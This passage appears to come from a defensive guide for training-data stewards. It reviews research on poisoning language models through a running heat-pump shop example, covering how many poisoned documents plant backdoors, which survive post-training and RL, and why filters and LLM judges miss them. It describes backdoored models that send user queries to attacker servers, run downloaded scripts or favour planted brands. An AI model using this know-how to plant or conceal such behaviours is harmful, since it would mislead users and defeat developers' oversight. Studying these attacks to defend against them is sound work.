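Munir and colleagues found that TrustRAG held the earlier attack to a 2% success rate on one question set, but Yang and colleagues' newer attack succeeded against it 48% of the time on questions from the same source. Although the experiments used different models and settings, a low success rate for a known attack is weak evidence that a defense will stop the next one. Munir and colleagues did not test TRIS against the newer attack or against attackers who knew how TRIS worked.

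A developer can inspect this route directly by running a protected message through the search system and reading the documents it returns. No similar method lists the training texts behind an answer, so the developer needs to check the searchable collection and the training data separately.

### Five versions of the heat-pump question

Suppose a developer is choosing protected messages for an online shop that sells heat pumps. A customer's question could reach the assistant in any of these forms, listed from most to least predictable.

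| How the question arrives | What Ostrel's maker could know | What to put on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A button on the shop's website sends "Compare the Halvmark 6 and the Ostrel 40" | The exact text, if the website shows it | That sentence, word for word |
| A form asks for the size and location of the home and inserts the answers into a standard question | The template, but not the customer's answers | The template, filled in with a range of typical answers |
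| The customer types "Halvmark 6 or Ostrel 40, which should I get?" | The meaning and both names, but not the wording | Several rewordings, some with the brands in the opposite order |
| The customer types "What's a good heat pump for an old house?" | The task and topic | A sample of open requests for heating advice |
| After a long private conversation about noise, money and a difficult neighbour, the customer types "So what would you do?" | At most the topic | A few invented conversations to represent the many possible ones |

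The button comes first because tests of other questions are least likely to reveal an attack on it. If the poison affects only the button's sentence, the developer has to test that sentence to find it. An attack on the private conversation would probably have to change heating advice much more widely, so the open requests in the fourth row should give some warning. A few invented conversations are still worth testing because some planted behaviours depend on how a person writes.

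The developer should first choose the messages where a changed answer would do serious harm, because predictability alone is not enough reason to list a message. A form that asks for the shop's opening hours is as easy to predict as the comparison button, but a wrong answer about opening hours would waste the customer's trip, while a wrong comparison could lose them thousands of pounds. The developer should then use the ranking to decide how to represent each chosen message, and add a few related questions to each entry to show how far a change spreads. If the list is still too long, the developer can ask several earlier versions of the assistant the same questions and give priority to the questions whose answers vary, though the evidence for this method comes mostly from images.

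Changing the button's sentence would stop an attacker from relying on an exact copy, but the results on paraphrases suggest that this alone is weak protection. The date of the wording still matters, because if the shop wrote the sentence after the developer finished collecting training data, nobody outside the shop could have copied it into that data, though they might have guessed something close. An attacker could easily have copied a sentence that had been on the website for years. The developer should also keep the finished list private, since an attacker who saw it would know exactly which messages to target.

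## Judging whether the effect would survive clean data and further training

An attacker who correctly predicts the customer's question still faces two obstacles. The poison is a tiny part of a dataset full of ordinary text, and the developer trains the model again after pretraining, usually on cleaner data. Experiments since 2024 suggest that clean data or further training can remove some effects but not others.

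### Counting documents instead of percentages

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether clean text simply dilutes poison. If it did, an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, and larger datasets would be safer. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each dataset that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, including repeat runs.

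The measure of damage was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Anthropic, which took part in the study, calls the older assumption that attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the data unrealistic, because it implies amounts of poison that would probably never exist. A steward who hears that suspicious text makes up less than 0.001% of a dataset should ask how many documents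 that is.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they warn that more complex behaviours may need more poison. Gibberish after a fixed phrase is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be, because the model doesn't have to understand a question and the poison doesn't have to displace a usual answer. Recommending the Ostrel 40 to somebody comparing heat pumps is harder because it requires both.

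They also found that clean training can weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds for three ways of mixing in the poison, although all three had started near 100%. A test straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long an effect will last.

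### What lasted through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether pretraining poison survives post-training. To test four attacks, they pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and applied DPO.

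| Aim of the poison | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and no detectable change without it |
| Repeat private text from the model's input | Yes | In all but the smallest model, more text leaked than a hand-written extraction prompt got out of clean models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers, though the trigger often made the text incoherent |
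| Prefer one product, or accept a false comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The last attack is the closest to the heat-pump case because the user writes an ordinary question. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and wrote 50 questions about each. They used 40 questions from each set in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, even on questions they had not seen in training.

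That result has important limits. As in the comment-section study, the researchers compared the probabilities of two ready-made sentences, and a shift in those may not change what an assistant writes. The attack also used a lot of poison. The 0.1% of the data it poisoned came to 100 million tokens, or roughly a million for each comparison. The study's often-quoted figure of 0.001% comes from the gibberish attack, the only one the researchers tried with less poison. Their models also trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

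Ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor that the harmful-request attack had planted in pretraining, whereas earlier work had found that safety training did not remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, in which case a more capable model might retain it.

### Agents trained from scratch

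Hu and colleagues tracked the effect of poisoned data through every stage of training an agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They then trained the models on clean data to carry out requests by writing computer commands, using fine-tuning on examples, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

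For the 4-billion-parameter model, the reported success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and stayed about the same after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Before post-training, the average was only 30.2%, so a developer who tested the model then would have underestimated the danger. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the model not yet knowing the agent's conversation format.

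The 92.7% figure needs careful interpretation, as a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), points out. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each test request and counted a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses. Hu and colleagues justify the 32-response measure by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The heat-pump customer asks once, so the per-response rate is the right measure for that case.

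Comparing the two measures also reveals how unevenly the effect was spread. If every response had the same independent probability $p$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one hit in 32 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

With the study's other trigger, 1.8% of individual responses contained the command. If every request were equally likely to produce it, about 44% of requests would have done so at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The hits must therefore have clustered on a small number of requests. Xu and colleagues found similar differences between target images, and in both cases the average is a poor guide to any one message or image.

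That weaker trigger was a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The stronger trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user's own request might well include. It worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so the models had learned the general pattern. The ordinary trigger is more relevant to someone worried about messages that other people write.

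However, part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from how well the command suited the request, rather than from the difference between the triggers. The requests with file paths were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible reply. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary command-line requests without a trigger, but the reported controls did not include setup requests with other companies' paths, which would be the best test of how precisely the attack was aimed.

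Larger models were more vulnerable, with success rates on the 32-response measure of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from smallest to largest. The rate also varied by chance, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three training runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The main experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a single run with the rare string, only 1.4% of requests produced a hit in 32 attempts. Evidently, 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour, at least after post-training.

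Poison documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose reached the 92.7%, while imitation conversations between a user and an agent reached 3.2%. A reviewer who searched a crawl only for planted conversations would therefore miss the more effective poison.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments described so far, clean data either made little difference or weakened the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data strengthened it. They named the phenomenon after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

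The researchers' main experiment uses subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated text. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

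Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 20 times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4%.

The proposed explanation is that clean data settles an ambiguity. Every poisoned example is both a number task and a message from Michael, so training could link German to either. Suppose the model links it to the task with strength $u$ and to the name with strength $v$. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the researchers' regression model amounts to choosing $u$ and $v$ to minimise

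$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a+q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2.$$

The first term is large when the model fails to fit the poisoned examples. The second is the cost of linking German to the task. It grows with the number of clean examples, which contain the same task without the trait, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely those tasks match the poisoned ones. The third is the cost of linking German to the name. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the pull towards the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a far more prominent part of each example than a single name. The solution for the name is

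$$v=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

In an ordinary chat, Michael's message contains his name but no number task, so $v$ is the share of the trait that will show. The researchers' illustrative constants are $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples:

- **No clean examples:** $v = 1/(1+0.3+30) \approx 0.03$, so the trait hardly shows.
- **1,000 matching clean examples:** $v = 1/(1+0.3+1.43) \approx 0.37$.
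- **100,000 matching clean examples:** $v = 1/(1+0.3+0.015) \approx 0.76$.

If the clean data has nothing in common with the task, $q$ is 0 and $v$ stays at 0.03 however much the developer adds. Consistent with this, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%, and so did removing the names from all the examples. The model is only a rough guide, though, because it can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small language model, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data at all.

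The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael, answered with bird names out of use since the nineteenth century. After training on this data alone, the model answered Michael like somebody from that century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised the rate to 71.9%.

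In some well-documented cases, clean data has weakened or prevented similar effects. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. They also cite a study in which poison making up less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on harmful requests in general. In their own experiments, adding clean data weakened the effect once each batch of training examples contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Poison in pretraining data is usually diluted much further than that, and they did not test pretraining.

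The finding is therefore more of a concern for fine-tuning sets than for web crawls. Suppose a developer buys a batch of home-heating answers, trains a small model on that batch alone and sees nothing wrong. The batch could still plant a behaviour after the developer mixes it with similar answers from other suppliers, if something such as a template or a recurring name sets it apart, so the developer would need to test a model trained on the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, but they have not tested this.

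Another precaution is to add good examples that contain the suspected trigger but not the trait, which under the regression model would raise $c$ and lower $v$. Raising $c$ from 1,500 to 15,000 in the last calculation would cut $v$ from 0.76 to 0.24. A developer who knows which messages need protection could include honest answers to them in the fine-tuning data, although no experiment here measures how well that works.

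### When reinforcement learning rewards the planted behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high score more common, and this can include a planted behaviour. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally forward a user's question to a server the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of answers, too rarely for a spot check to catch. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the training questions and between 13% and 30% on questions from other datasets.

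The rate rose because the server returned correct answers. The training method samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If only one answer in a group of four is right, and it is right because the model consulted the server, it scores 1 against an average of 0.25, and training reinforces the consultation along with the answer. Under the listed settings for Qwen3-8B, each step produced 64 answers, so a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear only about once every 16 steps. That helps explain why the measured rate stayed at zero for 144 steps before climbing to nearly 100% by step 300.

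Reinforcement learning did not always amplify the behaviour, and the same training failed to bring it out when Lai and colleagues started from a model with less poison in its fine-tuning data. They expect training to leave a behaviour unchanged if it does not affect the reward and to suppress it if it lowers the reward. Hu and colleagues' results fit this account, since reinforcement learning hardly changed their agents' success rate with the ordinary string and slightly lowered it with the rare one.

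One experiment went beyond forwarding questions and changed the model's brand preference. The server's replies recommended a make of 3D printer and asked the model to copy the recommendation. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 103 held-out questions about 3D printers. Mentions of the promoted brand rose from 7% to 68% during training, while mentions of the brand the model had originally favoured fell from 64% to 21%. The preference had become part of the model and appeared even when the model did not contact the server.

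This is the strongest effect on answers to natural product questions in any of these studies, but Ostrel's maker could not achieve it by publishing web pages. The attacker needs poisoned examples in the earlier training data and a server that the model can reach throughout reinforcement learning, a combination that Lai and colleagues describe as hard to obtain. The attack also failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the recommendation as advertising and refused to copy it, although the same model learned to forward questions. The change affected 3D-printer advice in general, so it was much broader than an attack on one message.

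The main lesson for developers is to test the model again after reinforcement learning and to record which outside servers it contacts during training. General safety tools did poorly here. A language model that reviewed a sample of the training transcripts raised 22 alarms, and only one was correct.

### Messages that contain no trigger

Most of the durable effects in these experiments depended on a trigger. Because triggers are unusual, clean data seldom contradicts what the model has learned about them, but a developer's clean data may contain many questions like the customer's.

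Clarke and colleagues showed the difference within a single setup by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. After training on 1,500 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 19–25% of unrelated questions. Mixing in 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to 3–6%, about the level of the original model. When the researchers attached a trigger to the risky examples, the same clean data still suppressed harmful answers to messages without the trigger, but the model gave harmful answers to about half of those with it. A developer who tested only messages without the trigger would have concluded that the clean data had worked.

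*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated earlier attacks on newer models and reached a similar conclusion. It reports that making a model insert a brand name everywhere was much harder than steering it with a trigger. Safety training after the attack affected models differently. In one model with a billion parameters, the attack succeeded 84% of the time before that training and 86% afterwards.

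The evidence is divided on whether a product preference planted without a trigger survives further training. Zhang and colleagues found that it lasted through fine-tuning and DPO. In the comment-section study, a preference planted with the same 0.1% share of poison mostly faded after clean fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, poison and post-training data, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Neither established whether an assistant would recommend another product when asked.

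*Layer of Truth* (2025) points out that developers also update models after release by continuing to pretrain them on new text. It found that a model's factual beliefs could flip after little exposure to poison during such an update, and that standard safeguards did not prevent this. The study tested facts rather than recommendations, but its poisoning used no trigger. The result also means that later training can add poison rather than remove it. If the heat-pump assistant's developer adds a fresh web crawl each year, Ostrel's maker gets another chance to plant poison each year, and a protected message that passed its tests before one update needs testing again after the next.

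## Filtering the dataset and reading the result

Developers can't count on later training to undo poisoning, so they have good reason to remove poison before training starts. Nearly every large training set already goes through several filters, but most of them remove badly written, repeated or unwanted text and catch poison only when it has the same faults. A steward who runs these filters and finds nothing still has to work out whether the heat-pump customer's question is any safer.

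### What each filter measures

Quality rules are the simplest filters, because they check only surface features of a document. The standard set, the Gopher rules, covers length, repetition and the proportion of symbols, according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025). *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, describes using similar rules to cut 252.6 billion web documents to a workable number. Such rules could remove random characters or a page that repeats "buy the Ostrel" hundreds of times, but a well-written review recommending the Ostrel 40 would pass.

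Learned quality scores come from models that rate how good a document is. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a language model with 32 billion parameters rated Portuguese training documents for educational quality and toxicity. Such scores could catch clumsy or abusive poison, but they could miss false claims that are well written.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find, because they produce the same hash. For near-copies, developers usually break each document into short overlapping sequences of words and compare the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ by the share of sequences they have in common:

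$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Comparing every pair of documents in a web crawl would take far too long, so a method called MinHash gives each sequence an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest from each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability $J(A,B)$, so repeating the process with different random numbers gives a good estimate of $J(A,B)$. The Olmo 3 developers used both methods, then removed passages that recurred within otherwise different documents.

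Deduplication could catch an attacker who posts the same recommendation on a thousand pages, but it normally leaves one copy and misses reworded versions. It also removes the evidence of repetition, so a dataset steward should record the number of copies first.

Perplexity filters remove text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

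which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Rare trigger strings and gibberish raise it. Fluent sales copy does not.

Keyword rules remove documents that contain listed words, or words that are much more common in the dataset than in a trusted reference collection. A rule for "Ostrel" would find most direct poison about that brand, along with every honest review of it. The rule would miss indirect poison that never names the brand.

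Anomaly detectors look for examples that differ from the rest. Many convert each text into a list of numbers representing its content, learn where ordinary examples lie, and flag those far from them. They might pick out a few heating questions in a set of mathematics problems, but the same questions would look normal among other shopping advice. Other detectors flag examples that the model still predicts badly after some training.

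A language model acting as a judge can assess the meaning of each example against written instructions. It could flag, for instance, a chemistry solution that recommends a heat pump for no reason. But it is usually given one example at a time, and each may be harmless by itself. It also needs some indication of what to look for.

### Web pipelines tested on known poison

In November 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild* reported the broadest test so far of whether ordinary web filtering removes poison. The researchers rebuilt four public pipelines, three for text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and one for code (StarCoder2). They ran three published poison sets through these pipelines and compared each poisoned example with its clean original. One set had 445 film reviews with a rare trigger word, another had 180 pieces of code, and the third had 2,000 examples designed to plant a backdoor in a model's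 safety training.

The survival rates of poisoned and clean examples differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and where the gap was largest, the poison survived more often. The Gopher rules alone also kept a larger share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones in two of the sets, by up to 10 points. The rare trigger word made a small difference when the researchers added a perplexity filter, which removed 3.4 points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. None of the published text pipelines includes such a filter.

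The researchers also tested 1,971 pieces of text and code from the Poison Fountain feed. Used alone, the quality classifier from DCLM-baseline rated 42.6% of the feed's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. The complete DCLM-baseline pipeline kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, while FineWeb kept 13.0% and C4 kept 50.8%.

The low figures are less reassuring than they look. One rule about the make-up of words accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often than it removed the poison. FineWeb kept 0.3% of a sample of real documentation. The pipelines were removing a style of writing that most of the poison happened to share. The same was true of most of the planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

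Poison Fountain's code, however, passed through StarCoder2's filtering pipeline almost as often as ordinary GitHub code did (93.6% against 95.0%). Three people checked a sample by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the code files before filtering and 65.2% of those that remained, so filtering did almost nothing to select correct code. Language models were not a good substitute for the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the people scored 0.92 against one another.

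The researchers found a page of nonsense generated by one of these tools, a crawler trap called Nepenthes, in the released FineWeb dataset. The crawl it came from had captured 34 such pages, and the rebuilt pipeline keeps about 3% of them, so we would expect about one to survive filtering.

These results are good evidence that web pipelines don't check whether text is true or code works. They are weaker evidence about an attack on one chosen message, because none of the poison was designed for that and the researchers did not train models on the tools' output.

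### Detectors and judges tested on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for more intensive checks, but the results are not much better. Perplexity filters can fail because poison written by a language model tends to be unusually predictable. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless ones, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would have removed harmless answers first. In *PoisonedParrot* (2025), which studies poison that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text, a threshold strict enough to remove most of the poison would also have removed most of the clean data.

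Perplexity and quality filters work better against text that an attacker has computed without trying to make it readable. A quality classifier rejected all of the poison made by Bouaziz and colleagues, who expect that a perplexity filter could remove it too.

Filtering by how badly the model predicts each example did no better than chance in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, to make it refuse certain requests. Discarding the worst-predicted half of the data removed only 48% of the poisoned examples. Refusals were easy for the model to learn, so it did not predict the poisoned examples unusually badly.

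In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean mathematics examples. They ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, for a total of ten configurations including the judge. They set the detectors to flag 2% of the data because that was roughly the true share of poison, but a real steward would not know that share.

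Five of the ten configurations found no poisoned examples, although the paper's text describes this as most of them. The best configuration, which applied the CVDD detector to the responses, found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The judge found 4% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is slightly worse than picking examples at random.

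Counting repeated instructions is a simpler check that might have worked better. The reported rates imply that the poisoned examples shared only about five distinct instructions, while the clean instructions were nearly all different, so the count should have exposed the poisoned group, much as sorting by task would have exposed the planted poems in PoisonForge. This poison was meant to make a model reveal other contributors' questions, so the exact detection rates may not apply to poison that changes a recommendation.

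### Phantom Transfer

The hardest case for data filters so far is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), first published in February and later extended to cover 11 defences. The attack targets a model's attitude to a named entity rather than its answer to one message. The researchers fine-tuned models on large sets of short, everyday answers that appeared unrelated to the target. They asked each model 50 versions of a question, such as what its favourite country was, and counted the answers that named the target.

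The main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Across 32 training runs without any defence, the models named the target in 51% of answers on average. Models trained on comparable clean data did so in 0.25%.

The results below are averages over 16 runs for each defence, covering four models and four targets. One of the 11 defences was a control that deleted a random tenth of the data.

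| Defence | Share of poisoned examples flagged | Answers naming the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | Not applicable | 55.7% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a public dataset | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the same data | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
| Judge that first looks for suspicious themes | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| Judge told the target and how the attack works | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
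| Another model rewrites every answer | Not applicable | 35.9% |

The researchers tuned the word-frequency filter to flag about 5% of harmless examples. It flagged about the same share of poisoned examples, so it did no better than flagging examples at random. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than it flagged in any poisoned dataset. Rewriting every answer reduced the poison's effect the most, but the effect was still more than a hundred times the clean level.

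Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defences on one model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them looked for unusual examples in numerical representations of the text. With these defences, the model named the target in 50% to 63% of answers, averaged over the four targets, compared with 63% without a defence. The fifth was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. It eliminated the effect for Stalin, but the model still named the other three targets in 34% to 56% of answers.

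These failures aren't due to poorly built filters. The word-frequency filter and the uninformed judge both removed every poisoned example from an older dataset that used a made-up trigger word. A judge given a description of the attack also caught all the poison in four other datasets. The filters work when individual poisoned examples contain something to find, so a steward could easily conclude from such tests that they work on all poison.

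The effect also passed between models from different developers, unlike most of the subliminal learning described earlier. Data generated by Google's Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo 2 as well as Gemma 3. In a smaller test on three more models, the rates were 6%, 74% and 96% for Reagan, and 38%, 40% and 12% for Catholicism. An attacker therefore doesn't need a copy of the developer's model, but can't be sure how strong the effect will be.

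The effect also depended heavily on the target. In tests of 30 public figures on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, mentions of Albert Einstein rose by 56 percentage points, but 24 of the figures gained 8 points or less. Figures that a model already expressed admiration for tended to gain more, especially in the smaller models. If the same is true of brands, an obscure one like Ostrel would be a poor target.

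Another reason for caution is that, unless stated otherwise, the poisoned data made up the whole fine-tuning set. Mixing in enough clean data weakened the effect, which depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A firm that supplied one heating dataset among many would therefore find it much harder to poison the model. The researchers also did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

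In a variation closer to an attack on particular messages, the researchers made models favour Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting reliably stopped it, though the reverse pairing worked much less well. For the heat-pump customer, the comparable danger would be an assistant that favours Ostrel whenever someone mentions the Halvmark, which would still affect many messages besides the customer's.

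Nobody has established what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between subtle choices of wording and particular entities, each too weak to notice in a single answer. That would explain why checking the examples one by one fails. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) analysed the dataset as a whole instead and could often identify the general topic.

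*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a related problem in records of agents at work. Models trained on records that included harmful actions leaked information in 24.9% of tests. Removing every harmful action from the records lowered the rate only to 24.6%, while models trained on records that had been harmless from the start leaked information in 15.5% of tests. A steward who finds planted recommendations in a supplier's data should therefore consider discarding all of that supplier's data, not just the lines that contain them.

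### Why most flagged documents are harmless

When poison is rare, even a good filter's results are hard to interpret. Suppose a dataset contains 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. These figures are invented, and the catch rate is far higher than most measured rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
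|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 225 | 25 |
| Clean documents | about 100,000 | about 9.9 million |

If $p$ is the share of documents that are poisoned, $s$ the share of poison caught and $f$ the share of clean documents wrongly flagged, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.000025\times0.9}{0.000025\times0.9+0.999975\times0.01}\approx0.002,$$

or about 0.2%. A reviewer would read about 445 flagged documents for each poisoned one. Someone who read 300 at random and found nothing wrong would have learned very little, because there is a 51% chance of that happening even with all 225 in the pile.

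The total number of flags doesn't help detect the poison either. A clean dataset would produce about 100,000 flags, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 300, while the poison adds only about 220. For at least half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could flag no more than about one in 44,000 clean documents.

A developer could delete everything flagged without reading it, which would remove 1% of the data. The remaining 25 poisoned documents are fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor in the pretraining experiments, so the filter might well have stopped that attack. But if the attacker had planted 2,500 documents, the same filter would have left 250. Nobody has measured how many documents it takes to change one product recommendation, so the developer can't say whether 25 is safe.

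A second filter with the same catch rate would leave two or three of the remaining 25 poisoned documents if the two filters missed different things. If both tested for awkward writing and the 25 were well written, the second would catch none of them. The steward therefore gains more from a filter that tests a different property than from another version of the first.

The numbers are much better for small datasets. With 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, as in Furukawa and Oprea's test, the hypothetical filter would flag 90 poisoned examples and about 50 clean ones. A person could read all 140 in a day. The hard part is finding a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned examples.

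### Which filters are worth running

Quality rules, learned quality scores and deduplication are worth running on any large crawl because they improve the training data, and they also remove the crudest poison without extra work. Stricter settings are not necessarily safer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the usual thresholds removed a lot of good technical text, so Beam's developers separated technical pages early and treated them differently, with no classifier filter for mathematics. A steward should find out about such exceptions, because one set of test results won't describe the whole dataset.

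Perplexity and keyword filters are useful for narrower jobs, such as removing strange strings or an already reported trigger. They miss poisoned text that reads fluently, so tightening them until they remove large amounts of ordinary writing has little benefit.

Anomaly detectors and language-model judges are better for choosing what a person should read first than for deleting examples automatically. They make the most sense on fine-tuning data and on the documents closest to a protected message, where the judge can be given specific instructions, such as to look for unrequested recommendations. Before trusting the judge's results, the steward should test it on known poison and on clean data of the same kind, as Draganov and colleagues did, and record how often it flags each alongside the result.

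How much filtering can achieve also depends on the attacker's aim. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data gave little lasting protection against toxic behaviour, and suggests that filtering may be fundamentally limited for behaviours that don't depend on precise information. A defender can search for and remove a false claim that the Halvmark leaks refrigerant, but a general preference for the Ostrel is harder to filter out because it could come from thousands of documents that contain no false claims.

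If the filters find nothing, the steward can reasonably conclude that the dataset contains little of the kind of poison they caught in testing. It may still contain fluent or indirect poison, or a few poisoned documents that the filters missed. The result also applies only to the dataset as it was when filtered, and Clarke and colleagues showed that a batch that seems harmless alone can change a model once the developer mixes it with other data. Someone still has to ask the assistant which heat pump it recommends, because filtering the data doesn't test the model's answers.

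## Searching for what the filters missed

Filters screen every document without any information about which answer an attacker wanted to change. A steward with a list of protected messages can instead work back from those messages to the training data. The steps below are in the order a developer would reach them. Each step misses some kinds of poison, and the later ones depend on records that someone must start keeping before training.

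### Keep records of everything that goes in

For each training example, the steward should record the source, the date it arrived, who could have changed it, and a hash of the exact text used in training. If a model wrote the example, the record should name that model. Keeping these records mainly requires storage and engineering work. Nobody can reconstruct them later, because web pages disappear and suppliers forget who wrote what.

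Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can also hide their own changes. Engineers commonly prevent this by chaining the entries, so that each hash depends on the one before:

$$h_i=\mathrm{hash}(h_{i-1},\,e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the new entry. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it. An insider could still recompute the whole chain, so someone outside the team needs to hold a copy of the latest hash.

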